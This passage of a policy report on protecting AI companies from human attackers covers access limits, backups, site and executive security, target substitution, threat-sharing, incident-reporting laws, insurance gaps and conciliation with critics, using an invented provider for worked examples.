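Under least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its work requires. Mandiant gives the example of an API key that can read one storage folder instead of all of them. It also recommends replacing permanent keys with ones that expire quickly. An intruder stole a Cursor key from Fireworks AI and used it to reach more credentials. A narrow key that expired after an hour would probably have been much less useful to him. Least privilege mostly takes staff time, because somebody has to decide what access each program needs and help the engineers whose work stops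 when that decision is wrong.

Some commands are so destructive that no one should be able to run them alone. A week after attackers wiped tens of thousands of devices at Stryker, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) urged companies to require a second administrator's approval for such commands.

However, an intruder who can create administrator accounts can approve his own request, so a two-person approval rule also has to cover new administrator accounts and changes to the rule itself. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* cites an unnamed source who said the intruders used the account they had taken over to create a more powerful administrator account. Nobody seems to have published a count of the attacks that two-person approval has stopped, so the case for it rests on how it works. Each approval takes a minute of a colleague's time, or more in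 an overnight emergency.

Suppliers need the same limits. The National Law Review reports that 48% of the breaches in Verizon's study involved third parties, and that such breaches had increased by 60% in a year. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* recommends multifactor login for vendors, removing their unused accounts, and writing security practices into their contracts.

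A company can also wait before installing software updates. The malicious versions of LiteLLM that led to the Mercor breach were available for about 40 minutes, so anyone who waited a day would have avoided them. But waiting a day for every update also leaves known flaws open a day longer. A sensible compromise is to delay routine updates and let a person approve urgent security fixes.

### Keeping the service running

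Traffic filtering sends incoming requests through a network that can absorb a flood and drops requests that look fake. Hacktivists' requests to a chatbot may look real, so an AI developer also needs to limit how much computing each account can use. Only 2% of the hacktivist attacks in ENISA's European figures caused an outage. Filtering may be part of the reason, but many of the attackers were also weak. Filtering can also prolong an outage unrelated to any attack, as a provider's automatic protection did at OpenAI in July 2026.

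Backups help against ransomware and wiper attacks only if the intruder can't reach them. The Danish host CloudNordic lost both of its backup sets. A company can keep a copy disconnected from its network, or in storage that even an administrator can't erase for a fixed period. Calder Fen Cloud, the invented compute provider, would pay $50,000 a month to keep 10,000 terabytes at a monthly rate of $5 per terabyte. A backup of model weights is one more copy for thieves to steal, so it needs to be encrypted, with the decryption key stored somewhere else.

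A company also has to know how long recovery takes. Suppose ten technicians can each restore 20 laptops a day by hand. Restoring the 40,000 laptops that Stryker lost would take them

40,000 ÷ (10 × 20) = 200 days

Stryker needed only about three weeks to recover, but its adjusted profit for the quarter was $2.60 a share, below the $2.98 analysts had expected, according to MarketBeat's *Stryker (NYSE:SYK) Releases Earnings Results, Misses Expectations By $0.38 EPS*. Tariffs and interest costs also reduced its profit. A rehearsal with 100 laptops would take a few days' work and show whether a company's recovery plan would take closer to two weeks or 200 days.

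Keeping spare capacity at a distant site is by far the most expensive defense. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip per hour, a developer with 100,000 chips would pay about $175 million a year to keep another 10,000 idle. It can recover much of this cost by using the spare chips for work that can stop at any moment, such as experiments. The reserve provides little protection if both sites share a power line or an administrator's login.

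### Protecting sites

Fences and doors rarely stop a determined intruder, but they delay him, which helps only if somebody already knows he is there. Suppose an intruder at Calder Fen needs one minute to cross the fence, three to get through the outer door and four to get through the inner one, and guards take six minutes to arrive. If an alarm sounds as he crosses the fence, he still needs seven minutes to get through the doors, so the guards arrive in time. If the first alarm sounds when the outer door gives way, he needs only four more minutes and the guards arrive too late. Calder Fen might therefore gain more from a sensor on the fence than from a much stronger inner door.

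There is some evidence that guards help. In Lithuania, extra guards and a warning from the security services helped prevent serious damage to Starlink equipment. A guard in Anthropic's lobby stopped the man who had followed an employee past the badge reader. The Wall Street Journal reports that Anthropic tells its guards to calm people down and not to detain them. That seems wise, since most upset visitors aren't dangerous and a struggle could make one of them dangerous.

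### Protecting people

An attacker needs an address to target someone at home, and dozens of "people-search" websites sell them. Companies can pay a service to request the removal of their employees' listings. In 2024 Consumer Reports tested seven of these services on 13 people-search sites and found that they had removed only 35% of the listings after four months. Manual requests by its testers removed 70%. One of the better services cost about $20 a year, so price was a poor guide to quality. Californians can now send a single free request to every data broker registered with the state.

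Removal doesn't reach property records, old news stories or a list that someone has already posted. There is no good evidence on how many attacks it prevents, but it is cheap enough to be worth buying even if it prevents very few. Another cheap measure for AI companies is to discourage staff from wearing company logos in public, according to a security professional quoted by The Wall Street Journal.

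#### What companies spend on executives

Equilar, an executive-pay research firm, found that 37.8% of S&P 500 companies paid for security for at least some executives in 2025, up from 23.6% in 2021. Among the companies that paid, the median cost rose from $55,228 to $130,468 (Chen, *Early Look*, 2026). The median rose 20% in the last year. Observer's *How Much Big Tech Companies Spend to Protect Their CEOs* (2026) puts that increase at 37.8%, but it seems to have confused the increase with the share of companies that paid.

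Technology companies are hardly more likely than others to buy this protection. Equilar found that 38.1% of technology companies in the index bought it in 2025, up from 26.8% in 2021. But a few spend far more than the median. The table draws on company filings as reported by Observer, The Wall Street Journal and Mint's *Meta's Zuckerberg's $25 mn security bill is 9x Amodei of Anthropic*.

| Company | Latest annual spending | Details |
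|---|---|---|
| Meta | $27.4 million | About $25.1 million for Mark Zuckerberg, including private flights |
| Alphabet | $9.4 million | $8.8 million for Sundar Pichai |
| Oracle | $5.6 million | Up 85.5% in a year; mostly for Larry Ellison's homes |
| Nvidia | $4 million | All for Jensen Huang |
| Salesforce | About $4 million | Up about $1 million in a year |
| Palantir | Nearly $3 million | Up 150% in a year |
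| Anthropic | $4.04 million | $2.75 million for Dario Amodei and $1.29 million for his sister Daniela, the company's president |
| OpenAI | Not disclosed | |

At a hypothetical rate of $60 an hour, the median package of $130,468 would pay for one guard for about six hours a day. Keeping a guard on duty around the clock would cost about $526,000 a year. Many companies buy guards only for particular events, which may be why Meridian's *Executive Security and Personal Use of Corporate Aircraft Perquisites* (2026) gives a lower figure for personal guards ($41,000) than for protecting executives' devices, home networks and online privacy ($64,000). For the price of the median package, a company could give 1,300 employees two $50 security keys each.

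Spending on protection has risen because boards are worried, so the increase doesn't show that protection works. Philip Grindell, who runs a threat advisory firm, says boards respond to events rather than evidence (Newlands, 2026, *CEOs spend more on personal security as threats ‘on the rise’*). No study seems to have compared attacks on protected and unprotected executives, and attacks are so rare that such a study would need decades of data. The case for guards is obvious for someone like Altman, whose home a man allegedly firebombed, but much weaker for a little-known finance chief at the same company.

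### Does protection move the attack to someone else?

If Altman and Amodei become hard to reach, an attacker may choose a researcher who walks to work alone, a councilor who voted for a data center, or a supplier with no guards. This is called target substitution, and researchers have long studied it in crime and terrorism.

The criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder, such as locks, lighting and cameras. Some crime moved elsewhere in 26% of the cases they examined. In 27%, crimes in places or by methods that the measure didn't cover also fell, perhaps because offenders didn't know where the protection ended. When crime moved, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the original reduction.

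Terrorists may be more willing than burglars to switch to another kind of attack when one is blocked, since a group that wants hostages has little reason to care where it takes them. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that after airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking increased.

How likely a blocked attacker is to switch targets therefore depends on what the attacker wants. A ransomware gang will rob another company instead. Palestine Action went from targeting Elbit to targeting its landlords and insurers. But someone fixated on one executive probably won't attack her colleague instead, and whoever shot at Ron Gibson's door presumably had little interest in Sam Altman. Switching is most likely among organized groups and least likely among obsessed individuals, the people executive protection is mainly meant to stop.

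Even when protection reduces total harm, it can make some people worse off. Suppose that attackers go after executives ten times in a decade and injure someone 40% of the time, for four injuries. The company then hires guards, who cut the success rate against executives to 10%, and five of the ten attackers switch to researchers, whom they injure 40% of the time. The expected number of injuries is now

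(5 × 10%) + (5 × 40%) = 2.5

The guards have prevented 1.5 injuries, but researchers, who had none before, now suffer two.

Evidence from car theft suggests that a company can reduce this problem by giving every employee basic protection, which leaves fewer easy targets. Britain required steering locks only on new cars from 1971, and thieves in London turned to older ones. West Germany had required locks on all cars, and thefts fell overall. Protecting everyone is affordable if the company chooses inexpensive measures. Spending $130,000 on each of 2,000 employees would cost $260 million a year, while removing their addresses from people-search sites at $250 each would cost $500,000. The company could then reserve guards for anyone who receives a specific threat, whatever their job.

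#### Who should pay?

An employer should pay to protect its staff, including contractors, from risks that come with the job. Contractors often get less help. The employer also has some responsibility for risk that its defenses push onto others. A developer that requires strong security from a small supplier could pay part of the cost, since the supplier's weakness endangers the developer too.

Local officials are harder to protect. Gibson faced danger because of a public decision, and few councils can afford guards. But if a data center company paid for the security of a councilor who had voted for its project, residents would reasonably suspect a favor. A city could instead charge every large project a fixed security fee, whether or not officials support it, and let the police decide who needs protection, which may include officials who vote against a project.

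### Sharing warnings

Attackers often try several companies in the same week, so one victim's warning can help the others. After Cloudflare traced the 2022 login attack, it found signs that the attacker was also targeting other organizations, including Twilio, and warned them. AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about threats and security flaws. Sharing costs little, but the first victim gets no benefit from its own warning and may fear embarrassment or lawsuits, so companies tend to share less than would be best for all of them.

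Sharing technical details, such as the address of a fake login page, is fairly safe, but sharing people's names is riskier. If one company mistakes an angry critic for a threat and passes his name to five others, he may lose job offers without finding out why. Companies could limit shared names to people who have made a specific threat or tried to get into a building, and set a date for deleting the names.

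Police need some of the same information, and a company should arrange how to share it before an emergency. A named police officer should know the layout of the offices, which staff have received threats, and whom to call at night. The company should also decide in advance what it will hand over from users' conversations, so that staff don't have to debate the policy when an armed attacker may be on the way.

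### Do the new reporting laws cover these attacks?

Two state laws require AI developers to report serious incidents, but they cover very few of the attacks described so far. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law was written mainly with dangerous AI in mind, and theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a gang stole a frontier model's weights and demanded $10 million, the developer might have no duty under this part of the law to tell anyone.

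The definition would also normally exclude a denial-of-service attack, a wiped laptop fleet, a stolen API key, a firebomb at an executive's house, and an attack on a compute provider that develops no models. The law does more for prevention, because it requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Legislators amended it to follow California's definitions closely, so it probably has similar gaps.

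Other laws fill some of the gaps in reporting requirements. Companies publicly traded in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, which is why so much is known about the Stryker incident. State laws require companies to notify people whose personal data has been stolen. But no law seems to require a privately held AI developer to report a breach solely because its model weights were stolen. A confidential report to a government agency would let other developers check for the same intruder without giving a gang publicity.

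### What insurance leaves out

Insurance pays for damage and can also prevent some, because insurers may refuse to cover a company without multifactor login and usable backups. Its main weakness here is the war exclusion, which an insurer may invoke if a front group wipes Calder Fen's servers. If Calder Fen has $20 million of cover and a 30% chance of losing that dispute, its average payout on a full claim is only $14 million, and it may wait years for the money.

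Insurance against physical attacks has a similar problem. Ordinary property policies exclude war, so the owner of a data center hit by drones would need separate war cover. For terrorism, the US government shares insurers' losses under a program created after the September 11 attacks. The program applies only if the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism, which it has never done and can't do unless insured property and casualty losses exceed $5 million. Losses from a fire at a driveway gate would be far below that threshold, though a standard policy might pay for them as arson.

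Anthropic has told investors that its insurance may not be enough and that a catastrophic AI incident could be uninsurable, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The warning concerns harm caused by AI rather than attacks on the company, but the two could overlap if somebody stole a model and used it to cause a disaster.

### Would answering the grievances help?

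Physical security doesn't reduce the anger that motivates attacks. Abrams argues that pausing data center construction while states study its effects may ease some of the pressure behind the violence. She cites surveys in which only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about AI, and 31% trust their government to regulate it responsibly. People who believe that no lawful method can work have one less reason to avoid violence, and a lawful campaign that wins something shows them that such methods can work.

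The best evidence that conciliation reduces attacks is Laura Dugan and Erica Chenoweth's study of Israel's actions toward Palestinians from 1987 to 2004. Conciliatory actions tended to precede a fall in attacks, especially when they benefited ordinary Palestinians, while repressive ones generally did not. This is a correlation from a conflict between organized sides, so we can infer little from it about a lone man with a gun in Indianapolis. Dieter Rucht's finding that early concessions prevented the worst escalation over nuclear power is probably a closer match, though it covers only a few countries.

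The obvious objection to concessions is that they teach people that violence works. Researchers disagree about how often it does. The political scientist Max Abrahms found that the 28 terrorist groups he studied achieved only 7% of their policy goals. Robert Pape, also a political scientist, counted about half of the suicide campaigns he studied as winning some concession. Some of the gap comes from their different definitions of success. But the next attacker will act on his own beliefs about whether violence works, and he may credit a firebombing for a law that thousands of peaceful campaigners spent years winning.

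Governments and companies can reduce this risk by sticking to their timetables. If a council plans to vote on a data center in May and somebody shoots at a councilor's house in April, the council should still vote in May, on the same evidence about water, noise and electricity. Cancelling the project in a panic would reward the shooter, and approving it out of defiance would punish residents who had done nothing wrong.

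Seeking local consent works best early. If a company publishes its expected water and power use before it buys the land, residents can still influence the project. The company may lose some projects this way, but it risks losing them to local opposition anyway. International Business Times reports that Anthropic warned investors in a filing that opposition to data centers has become more organized.

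Openness about military contracts can draw attention to a supplier that few people had noticed. But hiding a contract works only until a journalist finds it, and the secrecy then becomes another grievance. A company can publish what it allows a military to do with its models, who checks compliance, and what happened when it found a violation, without revealing which data center it uses for the work. People who oppose all military use will still object.

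These policies would not deter a ransomware gang or Iran's intelligence ministry, and they might not deter a person in psychosis. They would probably prevent some violence by other people, but nobody can say how much. Most of them have better reasons behind them than preventing violence. Residents, for example, should have a say over a huge building next door even if none of them would ever hurt anyone.

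### Which defenses matter most against whom?

Unlike the other threats, insiders also require a defense at the hiring stage, which is to verify applicants' identities before setting limits on what they can access. Anthropic warns in its filing that people may apply for jobs under false identities to get at its secrets, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

| Adversary | Measures that matter most | What remains uncovered |
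|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking criminals | Security keys; narrow access that expires quickly; backups an intruder can't erase | Unpatched software flaws; threats to publish data already stolen |
| Hacktivists | Traffic filtering; limits on each account's use; removal of staff's private data | Requests that look real; failures at a shared supplier; data already leaked |
| Front groups | Two-person approval for destructive commands; rehearsed recovery; spare capacity elsewhere | Tools that only a state has; losses an insurer treats as war |
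| Violent individuals or cells | Threat assessment; removal of home addresses; guards for people under specific threat | Attackers who give no warning; researchers and local officials with no protection |
| Direct-action groups | Alarms at the outer fence; plans agreed with police; early talks with lawful critics | Power equipment on other people's land; groups that want the site closed whatever it offers |
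| Insiders | Identity checks; least privilege; two-person approval | What people remember; two insiders working together |
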